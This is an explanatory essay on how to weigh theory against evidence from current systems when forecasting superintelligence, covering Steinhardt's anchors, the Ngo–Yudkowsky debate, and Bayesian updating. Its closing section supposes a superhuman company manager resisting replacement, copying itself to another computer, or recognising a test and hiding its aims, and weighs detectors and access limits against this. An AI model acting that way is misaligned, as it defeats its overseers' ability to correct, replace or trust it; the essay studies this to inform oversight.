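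A regulator deciding whether to let a company run a superhuman system could know more about some aspects of it than others. She could rely on the laws of physics and computation without examining the system, but they would rule out few of the dangers she cared about. She would need evidence of its goals and its skill in the setting where it would work to predict what it would achieve. She would probably also need to know something about its internal mechanism to judge whether it would keep behaving well when conditions changed, and that mechanism is what people are least likely to understand.

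## How much should theory count against evidence from existing systems?

Genewein and colleagues describe two ways to learn about superintelligence, and each has a weakness. Extrapolating from below, using present systems and trends, may miss how superintelligence differs from them. The approach from above relies on the theory of AIXI, which is far from anything engineers have built. When the two approaches disagree, researchers have to decide how much to trust each.

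Errors in extrapolating from existing systems grow quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithms, which gives 11.25, and round down. If one forecaster assumed a factor of 8 and another a factor of 12, their forecasts of effective compute would differ 58-fold after ten years. More compute also doesn't translate directly into more ability. Scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and compute, have been highly predictive over limited ranges, but some simple ones have broken down.

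In discussing the approach from above, Genewein and colleagues compare AIXI with thermodynamics, which doesn't immediately explain how to build a combustion engine. The comparison is a little too favorable to AIXI, because an engineer can measure how close an engine comes to the thermodynamic limit, but nobody can calculate a system's exact Legg–Hutter score. They also describe work that might link the two approaches. Training a large network to predict text can be seen as a resource-limited version of Solomonoff's ideal prediction method, so present methods may lead roughly toward AIXI if developers add planning. They call these arguments neither complete nor conclusive.

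Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) describes a way around part of the dilemma. Suppose there were a billion AI systems, each only as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If they could develop molecular nanotechnology within a few years, we could conclude that a billion much more intelligent systems could too, without knowing how those systems think. This reasoning is sound for what a superintelligence could do, as long as it has every ability of the expert-level systems, but it doesn't help predict what a superintelligence would choose to do. It also can't show that something is beyond a superintelligence, because more intelligent systems might succeed where the expert-level ones failed.

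### Changes that come with scale

The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt thinks extrapolation will often miss important developments. In *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, he uses "emergence" for qualitative changes caused by increases in scale, and "phase transition" for the sharp ones. (ML is machine learning, in which a system learns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.) One of his examples is machine learning itself, which researchers had discussed since the 1950s but which became a dominant approach only in the 1980s and 1990s.

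Steinhardt thinks empirical findings often carry over surprisingly far, even across phase transitions, though he accepts that extrapolation can fail. For example, someone who had studied only bacteria would be right to expect people to have DNA, and nearly the same code for turning it into proteins, but might wrongly conclude that people reproduce by dividing in two. An *Appendix* to his series of posts contrasts physics, where symmetries and conservation laws make findings hold in new settings, with economics, where findings often don't hold. He places machine learning nearer to physics and biology because researchers can run quick controlled experiments. These experiments are good for discovering regularities, but they can't show that a regularity will hold in systems nobody has built.

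In a conversation in late 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how abrupt such changes would be. Yudkowsky argued that human history contained a threshold, perhaps in communication or culture, and that the history of AI would probably have odd thresholds too. Ngo replied that people will do whatever AI systems can't yet do, which should make AI's effects on the world more gradual. If another species had already had culture, he said, our ancestors could have learned it from them and would have developed more gradually. His argument is a good reason to expect gradual economic effects while people still work alongside AI, but it doesn't rule out a sudden change in how a system behaves.

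### Steinhardt's anchors

Steinhardt calls a reference class or source of analogy for predicting future AI an "anchor". According to *More Is Different for AI*, which introduces his series, most discussions of how AI might fail are anchored on either existing systems or humans. *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (Steinhardt, 2022) adds thought experiments, including reasoning about ideal optimisers. He gave each anchor a rough weight in a later post.

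| Anchor | Weight | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Current machine learning | 4 | 37% |
| Complex systems | 3 | 28% |
| Thought experiments | 2 | 19% |
| Evolution | 0.5 | 5% |
| The economy | 0.4 | 4% |
| Humans | 0.3 | 3% |
| Biological systems and corporations | 0.2 each | 2% each |
| Animals other than humans | 0.1 | 1% |

The first three anchors get 84% of the weight. Steinhardt uses several anchors because successful forecasters usually average over many worldviews and reference classes. He gives little weight to humans because they are a single example, while current machine learning and complex systems (systems of many interacting parts) are broad classes. Animals get the least weight because they are hard to study and because he expects future systems to be more capable than people, not less. If one of the three main anchors suggests a hypothesis that he can't strongly rule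 out after an hour's thought, he gives it at least a 30% chance of eventually gaining support from the other two.

He is not firmly committed to these numbers. He gives current machine learning twice the weight of thought experiments, but would accept someone doing the reverse. He considers a ratio of five to one in either direction indefensible, and he thinks many people use one without saying so.

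The relative weight given to theory and to evidence from current systems can change a forecast considerably. Suppose current systems suggest a 10% probability that a future system will resist someone who interrupts its task, while a thought experiment suggests 80%. A weighted average that counts current systems twice as much as the thought experiment gives 33%, and the reverse gives 57%. With five-to-one weights, the results are 22% and 68%.

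One reader objected that he found it hard to assign weights without a specific question, since future systems will probably resemble humans in some ways and not in others. He thought trying might even make people reason worse, just as rating one's support for a country from 1 to 10 might make it harder to answer factual questions about it. Steinhardt agreed that concrete disagreements are better, but defended the list as a quick way to expose strong disagreements that people usually leave unstated. He had already said that the right weights depend on the question.

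The objection is mostly right. In the example, the figures of 10% and 80% matter as much as the weights, and nobody can estimate them without knowing the question. The weights should also depend on the question. Thought experiments deserve almost no weight in a forecast of how much electricity a data centre will use. Evidence from current systems deserves less weight than usual in a forecast of how a system would behave once nobody could stop it, because no existing system has been in that position.

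### Ngo's demand for advance predictions

An anchor is useful only if we can tell a good theory from an attractive one. Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about this in September 2021, with Nate Soares moderating. Yudkowsky's theory was that capable minds choose roughly as expected-utility maximisers do, and he thought this structure was so simple that it would appear in very different minds. Ngo accepted for the sake of argument that the theory was deep. But deep theories usually have unexpected applications, as evolution did, so he asked what anyone had successfully predicted with this one.

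Yudkowsky answered that expected utility theory's predictions are easy to overlook because people already know them from common sense. Evolutionary psychology predicts that people will enjoy sex, and a sceptic can reply that everyone knew that. But without the evolutionary explanation, we would have no more reason to expect people to enjoy sex than to enjoy rolling down hills. Similarly, expected utility theory predicts that if a regulation stops people from making money in one way, they will look for another.

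Ngo objected that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits the data they already have, and that advance predictions are close to the only reliable protection against this. Yudkowsky pointed out that there are only two major examples of general problem-solving to learn from, natural selection and humans. He thought that people who modestly decline to theorise about these two end up relying on some other theory without admitting it. Ngo thought the small number of examples made it more serious that nobody had used the theory to predict anything new about them.

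Yudkowsky then asked what new prediction had ever come from the notion of probability. Ngo suggested applications of the central limit theorem, which explains why the sum of many small independent effects tends to follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky replied that by that standard he could claim every algorithm that uses expected utility as a successful prediction, though he thought this would be too easy and irrelevant to whether AI systems have utilities. He later explained that Newton's theory of gravity is a claim about the world, while probability is a tool for reasoning about it. For a tool, he said, we should ask how we know that some real thing comes close to the abstraction.

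Ngo wanted to settle first whether the abstraction is well defined outside a few artificial cases. He said that money flows and markets can be turbulent, but that doesn't make fluid dynamics a theory of the economy. If Yudkowsky couldn't state his theory fully, impressive advance predictions would at least show that it was more than a metaphor.

One of Yudkowsky's defenders argued that a critic should have to identify a specific way AI differs from the theory's other cases and show that the difference matters. Ngo replied that this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Other people have deep theories that connect AI with capitalism, symbolic logic or cultural evolution, and a listener who accepted every theory they couldn't refute would have to accept all of these too.

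Yudkowsky and Ngo were each partly right. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, like arithmetic, doesn't need to be confirmed by advance predictions. But Yudkowsky was also predicting that training will produce systems that closely fit the theorem's conditions. That is a claim about the world, so Ngo was entitled to ask for the kind of evidence that supports a theory of gravity.

### Engines, bacteria and excuses

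Yudkowsky didn't claim that his theory was as certain as physics. If the dispute had been about thermodynamics, he said, he would have ended it by telling Ngo that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine. Other participants used the comparison to explain why a good theory can survive an apparent failure. A heat engine's efficiency can't exceed 1 − Tc/Th, where Th and Tc are the absolute temperatures of its hot and cold sides. For an engine running between 500 and 300 kelvin, the limit is 40%. Someone who measures 50% should suspect a hidden source of energy before doubting thermodynamics.

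John Wentworth proposed testing utility theory in bacteria. Suppose a bacterium can turn substance B into substance A by using a unit of energy, and can also turn A back into B without recovering any. If it did both at once, it would waste energy. Wentworth predicts that, in general, we can assign a value to every substance in the cell, including its energy supply, such that the cell suppresses any reaction that lowers the total value.

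The cell should make A from B only if A is worth at least as much as B plus a unit of energy, and turn A back into B only if B is worth at least as much as A. Both can be true only if energy is worth nothing, so a cell that needs energy should suppress at least one of the reactions. The prediction is much less obvious with hundreds of reactions than with these two. Wentworth made it before seeing any experimental results.

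He added that if a cell did appear to waste energy, researchers would probably find that the waste did something useful, such as letting the cell respond quickly to a change. This raised the objection that no result could count against the theory, because its defenders can always look for another hidden benefit. Ngo similarly said that theories of capitalism are flexible enough for their supporters to explain almost any outcome.

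Wentworth answered that the theory predicts the hidden benefit. If researchers investigate the waste and find nothing unusual, that counts heavily against the theory. This is a good answer if someone decides in advance how thorough the search has to be. Biologists already know of apparently wasteful loops, called futile cycles, some of which turn out to produce useful heat. Each such discovery supports the theory a little, but only if researchers also report the cycles for which they found no use.

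Even if the theory succeeded completely in bacteria, that would be limited evidence about AI. It would show that natural selection removes waste from cells that depend on scarce energy. Wentworth distinguishes having consistent utilities from pursuing consequences, and thinks either can occur without the other. A bacterium has no plan for the future even if its chemistry fits a set of values, and a system with abundant resources could achieve its goals wastefully.

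### The record since 2021

When asked, Yudkowsky couldn't recall any notable predictions he had made between 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before AGI. His theory gave him little reason to expect that he could make them. In 2014 he didn't foresee that a program would beat the best Go players two years later, even though Go is a fully specified game, because it is hard to judge how much ability a task requires. He said Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, came closest to predicting GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

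Yudkowsky also said he had been wrong in 2008 to expect very rapid progress to come from AI systems improving themselves. Instead, developers made a great deal of progress by training networks on far more hardware. He didn't think this refuted his argument about self-improvement, which he called a correct argument about the wrong subject. Ngo replied that he had assumed, without saying so, that nothing else would make self-improvement less relevant, and Yudkowsky agreed. A theory can therefore be correct and still mislead people, if something it doesn't cover determines what happens.

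Ngo and Yudkowsky's disagreement about language models and science is easier to check. They imagined a successor to GPT-3 that could hold its own in a debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky said a system could do this by paraphrasing arguments it had read on the internet and still be unable to do science. Ngo expected that AI systems, before reaching AGI, would become better at research than people near the bottom of the human range. Yudkowsky suspected that training without much general intelligence would not reach even that level.

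By 2026 Ngo's expectation looked better. Genewein and colleagues don't consider present systems general enough to be AGI, yet they list results far beyond what most people could achieve. AI systems had constructed a proof that a fluid obeying the forced Navier–Stokes equations can develop infinite values in a finite time. They had also found faster ways to multiply matrices and moved a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Some items are only candidate proofs, and many of the reports come from the companies that built the systems, but producing a new proof or algorithm takes more than paraphrasing something on the internet.

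Yudkowsky could reply that these systems already have general intelligence in the sense he meant, so they don't test his suspicion about training without it. That may be true, but nobody in 2021 had specified how to recognise general intelligence. He also doubted that developers could match people just by enlarging GPT-3. This is hard to assess too, because developers have since added training by trial and error and given models much more time to reason.

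Forecasters who extrapolated trends had a mixed record. Cotra and Davidson, for example, did well on spending and the price of computing but badly on algorithms. The compute used for the largest training runs has been relatively easy to extrapolate because it grew steadily for a decade, about fourfold a year. But a forecast of compute doesn't indicate which tasks a system will master or what it will try to do. Extrapolation has therefore been more useful than general theories of agency for predicting the growth of AI, but much of that success concerns quantities that those theories don't cover.

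Theory has a better record in engineering. Epoch AI gives the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who argued in 1903 that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one first reached space. His equation gives a rocket's change of speed as its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of its full mass divided by its empty mass. Escaping Earth requires a speed of 11.2 kilometres a second. Even if we ignore air resistance and gravity, a rocket with an exhaust speed of 4.5 kilometres a second, roughly what hydrogen and oxygen can achieve, must start at about 12 times its empty mass to reach that speed. With an exhaust speed of 1 kilometre a second, closer to what gunpowder provides, the ratio is over 70,000.

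Epoch AI acknowledges that it chose successful examples and that including failed forecasts might make the record look worse. Tsiolkovsky also used laws that physicists had already tested and had good reason to think applied to rockets, an advantage that theorists of superintelligence lack. He predicted what was possible, but not when somebody would do it or what they would use it for.

Yudkowsky did make one firm prediction about what AI would not do. Ngo asked him to name the least impressive technology that his theory strongly ruled out before AGI killed everyone. He said he didn't think anyone could get an AI to build a system that makes two strawberries identical down to the cell without the world ending. The prediction is specific, but nobody could test it until AI was close to the level at which he expected disaster.

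### How much a failed prediction should matter

Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.5 to the theory that highly capable minds maximise expected utility, and then observes that present AI models behave inconsistently. Under Bayes' rule, which AIXI uses to update its hypotheses, how much this observation should change the probability depends on how capable a mind must be before the theory applies to it.

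If the theory concerns only the limit of capability, today's systems are likely to be inconsistent whether or not the theory is true. Suppose the theory starts with a probability of 0.5, and the probability of seeing inconsistency is 0.8 if the theory is true and 0.9 if it is false. Seeing inconsistency then lowers the theory's probability only slightly, to (0.5 × 0.8)/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9), or about 0.47.

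Suppose the theory also implies that models should become more consistent as they become more capable, and that researchers look for this trend and don't find it. If the probability of this result is 0.2 when the theory is true and 0.6 when it is false, belief in the theory falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The absence of the trend is much stronger evidence against the theory than inconsistency at one moment, because the theory made that absence unlikely.

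Weak evidence can add up. Ten independent observations like the first would reduce belief to about 0.24. But ten tests of models trained in the same year by similar methods aren't independent, and may together provide little more evidence than one.

Larger models have given more consistent answers about their preferences. Suppose this result had a probability of 0.8 if the theory were true and 0.4 if it were false. Someone who gave the theory a probability of 0.5 would then raise it to 0.67. But larger models might give more consistent answers just because they are better at answering questions. In that case, the result might have a probability of 0.7 even if the theory were false, and the theory's probability would rise only to 0.53. People who agree about what the experiments found can therefore disagree about how strongly the findings support the theory.

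Anyone who proposes a theory about highly capable minds should state roughly where it begins to apply. Suppose a theorist thinks that consistent goals will appear at one of five successive levels of capability, each equally likely, and that they will be obvious when they do. Systems then have a 2/5 probability of passing the first three levels without such goals if the theory is true, and are certain to do so if it is false. If this happens, someone who gave the theory a probability of 0.5 should lower it to 0.29. A theorist who instead moves the starting point each time the goals fail to appear, and stays just as confident, has avoided this reduction by changing the theory.

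### Hume's argument and the cost of waiting

Some critics think that reasoning without evidence deserves very little weight here. They cite the philosopher David Hume, who argued that we learn what causes what only from experience. We expect the sun to rise because it always has, not because we can deduce it from the idea of the sun. The claim that a sufficiently intelligent machine would cause a catastrophe is about cause and effect, and nobody has experience of such machines, so by Hume's standard reasoning alone could not establish it.

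Hume also warned against reasoning through too long a chain of consequences, because something will happen to upset it. If an argument has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of being true given those before it, the chance that all ten are true is about 35%. Modern followers of Hume add that history has been too complicated for even well-informed people to foresee; no blacksmith in 1450, for example, could have predicted the semiconductor.

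This is a good argument against confidence, but like other kinds of scepticism about superhuman minds, it also counts against very low estimates of danger. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that future evidence will justify a risk estimate of at least 5% must estimate the risk at 0.5% or more today, since 10% of 5% is 0.5%.

Evidence from existing systems doesn't remove the need for theory. Hume recognised that every inference from past to future assumes that the future will resemble the past. A researcher who tests today's models has to decide in which respects future models will resemble them, and the test results can't settle that without further assumptions. Anthropic, which describes its safety research as empirical, has acknowledged that some problems may appear only when AI systems are very advanced.

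Waiting for evidence can also do harm. Steinhardt warns that some failures may appear too quickly for people to wait until they see them. Suppose a planned system has a 5% chance of causing a loss of 100 units, and a precaution would prevent this at a loss of 1 unit. If tests have a 90% chance of revealing the danger in time, the expected loss from waiting is about 0.55 units, including the loss from taking the precaution when tests reveal a danger. Waiting is then better than taking the precaution now, which loses 1 unit. If the chance of a timely warning is only 50%, the expected loss from waiting rises to about 2.5 units, and it is better to take the precaution at once. The case for waiting therefore depends on how likely tests are to reveal the danger before it does harm.

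Some people conclude from Hume's argument that developers should learn how more capable systems behave by building them under strict regulation. This is sensible while the systems are too weak to do much damage. Beyond that point, building them could cause the catastrophe whose risk people were trying to assess.

### Working through a particular claim

Suppose a company's directors have hired a superhuman system to manage the company, and they hear that the system would resist being replaced. They can assess this claim in four steps.

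1. **Separate the theorem from the premise.** Turner and colleagues proved that for certain optimal and extremely patient agents, most ways of assigning rewards favour staying on. No experiment on a real system could overturn that. The premise is that this particular system is close enough to such an agent, and that its training didn't give it one of the goals for which stopping is better.

2. **Find the premise that most needs evidence.** A system that can manage a company can probably plan well, so there is less doubt about its competence. The directors know much less about whether it has goals that continue after its contract ends.

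3. **Ask whether the evidence would differ if the premise were false.** If the system resists replacement halfway through a project, it may only be trying to finish what it was told to do. A better test is to announce the replacement when all its work is complete. A system with no further goals should then do nothing, while one with lasting goals might copy itself to another computer. It might also do so in imitation of stories about machines that escape, so researchers should repeat the test with systems trained on different text. If it does nothing, the directors should ask whether it could have recognised the test and hidden its aims.

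4. **Act on more than one model.** Genewein and colleagues recommend that forecasters keep several quantitative models and revise them often, and the directors can choose precautions in the same way. Suppose they give a 30% probability to lasting goals that conflict with theirs, 50% to scattered, accidental errors of the kind that Hägele and colleagues expect, and 20% to no serious problem. A detector for hidden plans would prevent 80% of the harm in the first case and none in the second. Strict limits on what the system can access would prevent half the harm in either. If both cases would do equal harm, the limits are the better choice (0.40 against 0.24). If hidden plans would do five times as much harm as accidents, the detector is better (1.2 against 1.0).
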